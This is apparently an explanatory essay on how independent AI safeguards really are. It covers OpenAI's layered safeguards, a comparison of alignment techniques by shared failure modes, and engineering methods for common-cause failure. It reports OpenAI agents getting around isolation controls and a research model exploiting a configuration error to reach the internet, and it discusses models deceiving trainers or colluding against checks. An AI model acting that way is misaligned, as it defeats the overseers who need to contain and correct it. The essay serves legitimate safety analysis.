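A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors the model so that staff can intervene. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone.

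The company relies on the four layers to different degrees at different stages. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. When employees use a model for ordinary work, it relies mainly on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, investigations of suspicious use become more important. An assessor who counted four full layers at every stage would therefore be too optimistic.

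EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before they move to the next stage. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can check the decisions at every stage, so one misconception in that group could affect all of them. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but this helps only to the extent that the committee gets information from outside the advisory group.

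In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, a single internal service undermined both separations, so barriers that would have looked separate on a diagram had a common cause of failure. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

The September incident went better. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and monitoring detected it within 15 minutes. A person began to review the case three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. Monitoring caught what isolation had missed, but detection, review and stopping the work were all necessary.

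OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The stop happens on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no way to halt. Output also stops if the central stopping system becomes unavailable. These changes remove some common causes of failure, which is better evidence of independence than the number of layers. The published times do not measure how often two layers would fail together.

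Alignment and monitoring may also be less independent than they seem. OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor, and considers a model easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. If training went wrong, a model might both misbehave and be less honest in its reasoning, which would weaken two layers at once. AI control protocols, which use several monitors on a possibly untrustworthy model, need the same independence.

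### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai examined whether different methods of aligning AI systems would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI model to judge answers against written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.
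- Debate trains AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification uses a person to divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.

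They judged each technique against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which it has more than a negligible chance of failing:

- Cost. Developers may refuse to pay for safety in money or lost performance. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Debate is expensive, but AI judges might make it cheaper. The other four are already affordable.
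- Capability. A model may become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. People cannot reliably judge superhuman answers or debates, and a weak AI supervisor may be unable to judge a much stronger model. Representation engineering avoids the problem because it works on the model's internal activity, and iterated amplification because a person controls what the system learns.
- Early deception. A model that learned to pretend early in training could mislead its trainers under RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation. It might also fool representation engineering, which begins only after the model has become capable. In a debate, the opponent could expose the deception. Scientist AI should lack the goals that would motivate it.
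- Collusion. AI systems that should check each other may cooperate instead. This threatens RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate, but not RLHF, where people give the feedback.
- Emergent misalignment. Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. Researchers have shown this in models trained with RLHF, and Dung and Mai expect the same of RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate. Representation engineering could probably suppress it, because particular internal patterns accompany it.
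- Difficult evaluation. Judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it, which weakens the four techniques that depend on feedback.
- Bad generalisation. A model may behave well in training and badly elsewhere. Dung and Mai think this threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which does not use alignment training.

In the table, "yes" means that a technique is prone to the failure mode.

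| Technique | Cost | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Difficult evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
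| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Bad generalisation is the most widely shared failure mode, affecting six of the seven techniques. Capability, early deception, emergent misalignment and difficult evaluation each affect four. Dung and Mai are more pessimistic in their written explanations than in their table on three points. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and they call capability a failure mode for Scientist AI.

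RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to add to current training methods, but they are prone to the same five failure modes. Using all three may therefore add little protection over using one. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on current techniques carries high risk, and that developers should proceed more cautiously if the overlap is as large as it appears.

Dung and Mai also conclude that funders should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as other techniques. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes but cost too much for most companies, so publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop them. They consider Scientist AI the more practical of the two. They also recommend research on how models generalise from alignment training, and political action to make developers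 more willing to pay for safety.

Their most interesting suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, because bad generalisation is the only failure mode that clearly affects both. They acknowledge that it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. The combination would also give less protection than the table suggests, because if a model became too capable for people to judge its debates, only representation engineering would still work.

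High cost also differs from the other failure modes because it can keep a technique from being used at all, while the others leave gaps in the protection it provides. Scientist AI has a short list of weaknesses, but it protects nobody unless someone builds it.

The table rests on the two authors' judgement, not on measurements of how often the techniques fail together. They describe the analysis as exploratory, say that neither list is complete, and leave out monitoring and safety testing, which might fail under different conditions. A "yes" gives neither the probability of the condition nor the chance that the technique fails when it occurs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models generalise badly, and two techniques would each fail half the time if they did. The chance that models generalise badly and both techniques fail could be anywhere from zero to 5%. The table is useful for deciding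 which pairs to test, but it doesn't contain enough information to calculate a risk.

### Three layers around a chatbot

Suppose a developer wants to stop a chatbot from writing scam messages, and tests three layers separately. Refusal training teaches the model to decline, and fails for 5% of scam requests. An output classifier checks each answer before the user sees it, and misses 4% of scam messages. Account monitoring looks for suspicious customers, and misses 20% of scam requests. Multiplying gives a headline figure of

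0.05 × 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

Before trusting this figure, the developer should list what each pair of layers might share.

| Pair | Training data | Grader | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifier | Examples written from one policy document | One AI model that labels both refusals and scam messages | The same red-team requests |
| Refusal training and account monitoring | Past scams found because the model kept refusing a customer | One policy team that decides what counts as a scam | Accounts with many refused requests |
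| Classifier and account monitoring | Past scams that the classifier flagged | The same AI model, if it labels suspicious accounts too | Accounts that the classifier flagged |

Suppose the developer finds that account monitoring opens an investigation only when the classifier flags a message. Monitoring then cannot catch anything the classifier misses, so its 20% drops out of the calculation. The estimated risk rises to 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2%, five times the headline figure.

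The developer also finds that the refusal training and the classifier used the same examples. Both may therefore miss scams that don't resemble them, so the 0.2% figure is no longer supported. Without independence, the separate tests guarantee only that at most 4% of scam requests get past every layer.

Even that depends on the AI model that labelled the test results. Suppose it does not recognise a new kind of investment scam that makes up 3% of real scam requests, and all three layers miss it too. The classifier's true miss rate is then 3% + 0.97 × 4%, or 6.9%.

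| What the developer assumes | Scam requests that get past every layer |
|---|---|
| All three layers are independent | 0.04% |
| Monitoring relies on the classifier, which is independent of refusal training | 0.2% |
| Nothing about dependence, but the miss rates are correct | At most 4% |
| Nothing about dependence, and the grader overlooks the new scam | 3% to 6.9% |

Only the 4% figure still holds, provided someone has checked the classifier's miss rate without relying on the shared grader. It applies only to requests like those in the test, not to requests people have chosen because they get past the safeguards.

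The developer can improve on 4% by testing the layers together. Refusal training lets through 50 of every 1,000 scam requests, so the developer could run the classifier on those 50 answers. If it misses 10 of them, the measured joint miss rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. That is 25 times the headline figure, but it doesn't depend on the two layers being independent.

Account monitoring also often acts only after a customer has received a message, so it can stop later scams but not the first. Even stopping later ones requires staff to detect the problem, confirm it and close the account. The seven-day response plan in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly depends on every step.

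Monitoring could still become the most useful layer to improve. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's post-release investigations can combine information from several accounts, which a classifier that processes one answer at a time cannot do. If the developer's monitoring used payment details and sign-up patterns instead of relying on the classifier's flags, it might catch scams that the other two layers miss, much as Yang's pattern-matching rules caught actions that the AI judges missed.

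## Setting a bound that allows for dependence

Suppose a fuel tank has two overfill cut-offs, either of which can stop the flow, and each fails on 1% of the occasions when the tank is about to overflow. If they fail independently, fuel spills on 0.01% of those occasions. But independence is usually a false assumption. If the engineer assumes nothing about dependence, the Fréchet upper bound is 1%, which is a hundred times higher and the same as for a single cut-off. Engineers can justify a figure between the two in several ways.

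### The beta factor

The most widely used is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its partner, such as a power cut that stops both cut-offs. If each component fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at 1% and β at 10%, the two terms are 0.1% and 0.0081%, so both cut-offs fail together about 0.11% of the time, 11 times the rate if their failures were independent.

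Adding more cut-offs of the same kind cannot bring the risk below the first term, which is 0.1%. A third would lower it only from 0.108% to 0.100%. The formula gives the figure for independence when β is zero and the Fréchet bound when β is 100%. Between those values, the risk is roughly proportional to β, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well β is chosen.

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist for choosing β. The assessor answers 37 questions, such as whether the signal cables run separately for each channel (a complete route to the safety action, such as one cut-off) and whether the designers have had training in common-cause failures. The answers earn points, and a table converts the total into a β of 0.5% to 5% for control logic, or 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat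 object in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (2024) that the standard does not explain where the points come from.

Field data suggest that the scale's maximum is too low. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They counted the dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had not detected, then worked out how many were part of a common-cause event. The table compares their recommended values of β with those in the industry's 2013 handbook.

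| Equipment | Dangerous failures | Failures in common-cause events | β in 2013 handbook | Recommended β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

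Every recommended value is above 10%, the highest value the IEC checklist can give for this equipment. For a pair of shutdown valves that each fail 1% of the time, raising β from 5% to 12% roughly doubles the estimated risk, from 0.06% to 0.13%.

These values are uncertain too. Hauge and colleagues found 54 dangerous failures among level transmitters, 13 of them in three common-cause events, one of which disabled nine transmitters. Depending on the statistical method, the same records give a β of 13%, 18% or 24%. The reviewers also counted valves that failed together even when they protected different parts of a plant, which may overstate β for a truly redundant pair. Some installations had no common-cause events for a type of equipment, while others had a great many. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook 2021* (2021) has since updated the industry's values using much more data.

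The formula also becomes less realistic with more than two components, because it assumes that a common cause disables all of them. IGEM, the British gas engineers' institution, describes the basic model as one for simple pairs. The Norwegian industry uses correction factors for larger groups.

A bigger problem for software is that the checklist in Part 6 of the standard, from IEC (2010), covers only hardware-related common causes. Nobody has comparable records for AI checks, and the little evidence available suggests much higher values of β. In Yang's study of AI judges, the Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and both missed the same 5.2%, which corresponds to a β of about 46%. The checklist's maximum β of 10% would have predicted a joint miss rate of 1.9%.

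### Caps on what anyone may claim

Regulators can also refuse to believe very small numbers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, sets such a limit in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). When a system relies on redundant or diverse parts, its operator should not generally claim that common causes will disable it less than once in 100,000 demands. (A demand is an occasion when the system has to act.)

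ONR describes this figure as its judgement of the best that current data and methods could support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. An operator with exceptionally good data may argue for a better figure. Otherwise, an operator who needs higher reliability must provide at least two independent safety measures.

Suppose a reactor has three identical shutdown systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying these rates gives one failure in a billion demands, but under the cap the operator could claim no better than one in 100,000, even with a fourth system. A 2026 consultation draft, also titled *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, states in its principle on common-cause failure that common causes limit reliability however many redundant systems there are. That principle does not give a figure.

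A cap is easy to apply and needs no data from the system. But it only limits how low a risk people can claim, and the actual risk may still be higher. In the chatbot example, multiplying the miss rates of three layers gave 0.04%. A cap of one in 1,000 would have raised this to 0.1%, but testing two of the layers together gave 1%. An assessor should therefore use a cap to reject an optimistic number, and look elsewhere for evidence that the capped number is true.

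### A channel that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a special case in which multiplying is legitimate, described in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work grew out of the difficulty of assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. Its target was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

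Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it would never fail, however long it ran. They ask how likely B is to be imperfect, instead of how often it fails, and reason as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. It fails only if A fails on a demand and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
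3. The risk is then the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, and does not vary from one demand to the next. If we already know both probabilities, learning that A has failed on this demand tells us nothing more about whether B is imperfect.
5. The two events are therefore independent, and

risk ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would not give a valid bound, because if A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, and B is more likely to fail too, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem because in step 2 they already assume the worst about how an imperfect B behaves on hard demands.

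#### Why uncertainty brings dependence back

The argument assumes that the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice, an assessor who sees A fail during testing may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, and so have less confidence in B.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance of such a misunderstanding. Without it, A fails once in 2,000 demands and B has a one in 200 chance of being imperfect. With it, both figures are 11 times higher. On average, A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, so multiplying the averages gives one failure in 100,000 demands. But we should multiply within each scenario and then average the results:

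0.9 × (1/2,000 × 1/200) + 0.1 × (11/2,000 × 11/200) = 3.25 in 100,000.

The risk is more than three times as high because A and B tend to be bad in the same scenario.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate probability, C, that some common fault makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes

risk ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, borrowing from the caps that British assessors use. With the same figures for A and B as before, the total is two failures in 100,000 demands. If better engineering cut P(A fails) and P(B is imperfect) to one in 10,000 each, their product would fall a thousandfold, but the total would only halve.

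C must be large enough to cover all the dependence in the assessor's beliefs, and a figure taken from a regulator may be too small. The assessor who worries about misunderstood requirements would need a C of at least 2.25 in 100,000, more than twice the suggested value.

An alternative is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts", an approach that Littlewood and Rushby credit to Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo. If an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000, the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This holds however the two doubts are related. But it does not limit how badly the system might perform in the other 15% of cases, so it does not give an overall probability of failure.

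#### Which checks could qualify

Littlewood and Rushby think that careful assurance could support a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000, although they concede that nobody has experience of estimating such probabilities. A formal proof helps only if the specification is right. If testing finds a single failure in channel B, the developer can no longer claim that the channel is perfect and has to replace it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues have since studied a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

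An AI judge that has already missed some dangerous actions is certainly imperfect, so P(B is imperfect) is 1 and the bound is no better than A's failure rate. A simple device that physically disconnects a computer from the internet is a better candidate for B, if disconnection would prevent the harm.

### Testing all the checks together

The most direct way to allow for dependence is to run the same unsafe cases through every check and count how many pass all of them. The count reflects any dependence between the checks, so nobody has to estimate β or C.

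The difficulty is the number of cases. If the joint miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the highest joint miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is about

m = 3/n.

A test of 300 cases with no joint misses therefore supports a claim that the joint miss rate is at most 1%, and a claim of at most 0.01% needs about 30,000 such cases. If the test finds one or two joint misses, the developer needs more cases to support the same claim.

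| Joint misses found | Cases needed to claim 1% | To claim 0.1% | To claim 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Assuming independence appears to save a lot of testing. A developer could test two checks separately on 300 cases each, find no misses, claim a miss rate of 1% for each and multiply to get 0.01%. Reaching the same figure without the assumption takes 50 times as many cases. Yang's study had 560 dangerous actions, so even if one of its pairs of checks had never both missed the same action, the result could not have supported a claim below about 0.5%.

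Testing in stages, as in the chatbot example, can save some effort. If refusal training lets through 5% of 30,000 scam requests, the output classifier has to examine only 1,500. If it catches them all, its miss rate on those cases is at most 0.2%, so the combined miss rate is at most 5% of 0.2%, or 0.01%. But the developer still needs all 30,000 scam requests.

Littlewood and Rushby consider this kind of testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000, provided the test cases occur in the same proportions as in real use and the test oracle is sound.

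Test sets for AI systems can easily break the first condition. Suppose a developer reaches 30,000 cases by rewording each of 300 attacks 100 times. If versions of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, the test has only about 300 independent cases and supports a claim of 1%. The result also does not cover people who search for inputs that succeed.

### Designing checks that fail differently

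A developer can measure how much the checks overlap and reduce the overlap through better design. Hauge and colleagues distinguish between the root cause of a failure and the coupling factor that spreads it to several components. If sand in a pipe wears out two valves, the sand is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that both valves are in the same pipe. An engineer can filter out the sand or move one valve to another pipe. When the root cause is something like the weather, removing the coupling may be the only option.

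ONR lists several kinds of diversity, including different working principles, manufacturers, design teams and operating conditions. For example, one of the tank's cut-offs could use a float and the other could weigh the tank. Foam on the fuel might cause a false float reading but would hardly change the weight.

Different mechanisms also need separate evidence. If one laboratory tests both cut-offs using the same wrong fuel density, its reports could be wrong about both. Separate test sets and testers make such an error less likely to affect all the evidence.

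A second adjudicator can help more than another check. In the relief valve example, a 15% chance of a faulty gauge meant that the risk was at least 15%, however many valves the tank had. Suppose that comparing the gauge with one of a different design would reveal the fault nine times out of ten. If the workshop makes this comparison and corrects any fault it finds, the minimum risk falls to 1.5%.

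#### Looking for dependent failures

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls for a dependent-failure analysis when a design relies on two elements being independent. The analysis covers common causes and cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail. Cascades can be easy to overlook because the elements may have nothing in common except a connection. For example, the chatbot's account monitoring opened an investigation only when the classifier flagged a message. The beta factor would not reveal this dependence because calculations of common-cause failure usually leave out cascades.

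For AI systems that write and check software, Ghanem gives a list of what two systems might share and how to test for it.

| What may be shared | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Ask developers to disclose overlaps, or plant traceable examples in public sources |
| An underlying model or common ancestor | Compare the systems' errors on cases with known flaws |
| Training methods and developer | Compare judges from different developers, with authorship hidden |
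| Tools, prompts and reference material | Audit the configuration, and plant harmless hijacking attempts |
| Method of checking | Measure overlap separately for each type of flaw |
| The standard that they check against | Have whoever owns the requirement review the specification |

Buying the checker from another company deals with only part of this list. For example, both companies' models may still check the code against the same mistaken specification.

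An incident in 2005 shows why the analysis should include the parts that coordinate redundant channels. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on which two engines stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. That computer was calculating the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device also monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system passed on its alarm only if both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

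The aircraft had two computers and an independent monitor, yet one mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health made all of them ineffective. A diagram of only the computers and the monitor would not have shown this mistake.

### The cost in false alarms

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the A340's designers ignored the independent alarm to avoid false alarms, because the two computers had better information about the fuel. After the incident, investigators recommended letting the monitor trigger a low-fuel warning in all circumstances.

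Any check that can reject a case on its own can also reject a safe one. If five checks each reject 2% of safe cases, together they reject between 2% and 10%, or 9.6% if their false alarms are independent. The total is lower when the checks reject the same safe cases. Making the checks more diverse is therefore likely to raise the total, because checks that miss different unsafe cases will often reject different safe ones.

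Safe cases usually far outnumber unsafe ones, so it is easy to underestimate how many safe cases a new check will reject. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attempts at fraud, and its safeguards miss ten of those. A new check catches five of the ten but rejects 2% of legitimate requests, so it may block nearly 20,000 of them. That might be worthwhile if the five frauds would have been catastrophic, but probably not if they were clumsy emails.

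Littlewood and Rushby include this trade-off in their calculation of total risk. They multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes, then add the results. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money and can create hazards, so a second channel is worth adding only if it prevents more loss than its false alarms cause.

A plant that buys different types of equipment to avoid shared design faults may also get more maintenance errors. Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians who look after many different devices may go a long time without working on a particular one, become less familiar with it and make mistakes.

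### A procedure for setting the bound

These methods fit together in four steps:

1. Decide the structure. Work out which justifications back each other up and which must all be true. If each check looks for a different hazard, treat them as jointly necessary.
2. List what the redundant parts share. Include data, suppliers, specifications, graders, staff and anything that decides which part to trust.
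3. Price each shared item separately. Estimate the probability that it fails and the chance that harm follows, then add the results for all the items.
4. Bound the remaining risk with the method that fits the evidence, and add it to the total from step 3.

The table gives the choices for step 4.

| Situation | Figure for the remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Claims that must all be true | Sum of the doubts |
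| Redundant checks with separate miss rates only | Lowest miss rate |
| Redundant hardware with field data on similar equipment | Beta-factor estimate, using a β from the high end of the data |
| One check simple enough to be perfect | P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect), with C among the shared items |
| No joint misses in n representative unsafe cases | 3/n, at 95% confidence |
| Someone can search for inputs that pass | No figure from ordinary cases, so commission a directed search |

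The fuel tank example illustrates the steps. Suppose the 1% failure rates came from bench tests of the sensors. In the installed system, both cut-offs close the same valve, which sticks 0.2% of the time, and one technician calibrates both sensors. The engineer estimates a 0.1% chance that a calibration error disables both. Together, these shared causes contribute at most 0.3% to the probability that both cut-offs fail.

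Without evidence about how the sensors fail together, the engineer has to allow 1% for them, which makes the total 1.3%. Suppose the engineer then simulates 3,000 representative overfills and finds none that both sensors miss. The allowance for the sensors falls to 0.1%, at 95% confidence, and the total to 0.4%. A third sensor could now reduce the total by at most 0.1 percentage points, while a second valve on the same pipe could reduce it by up to 0.2.
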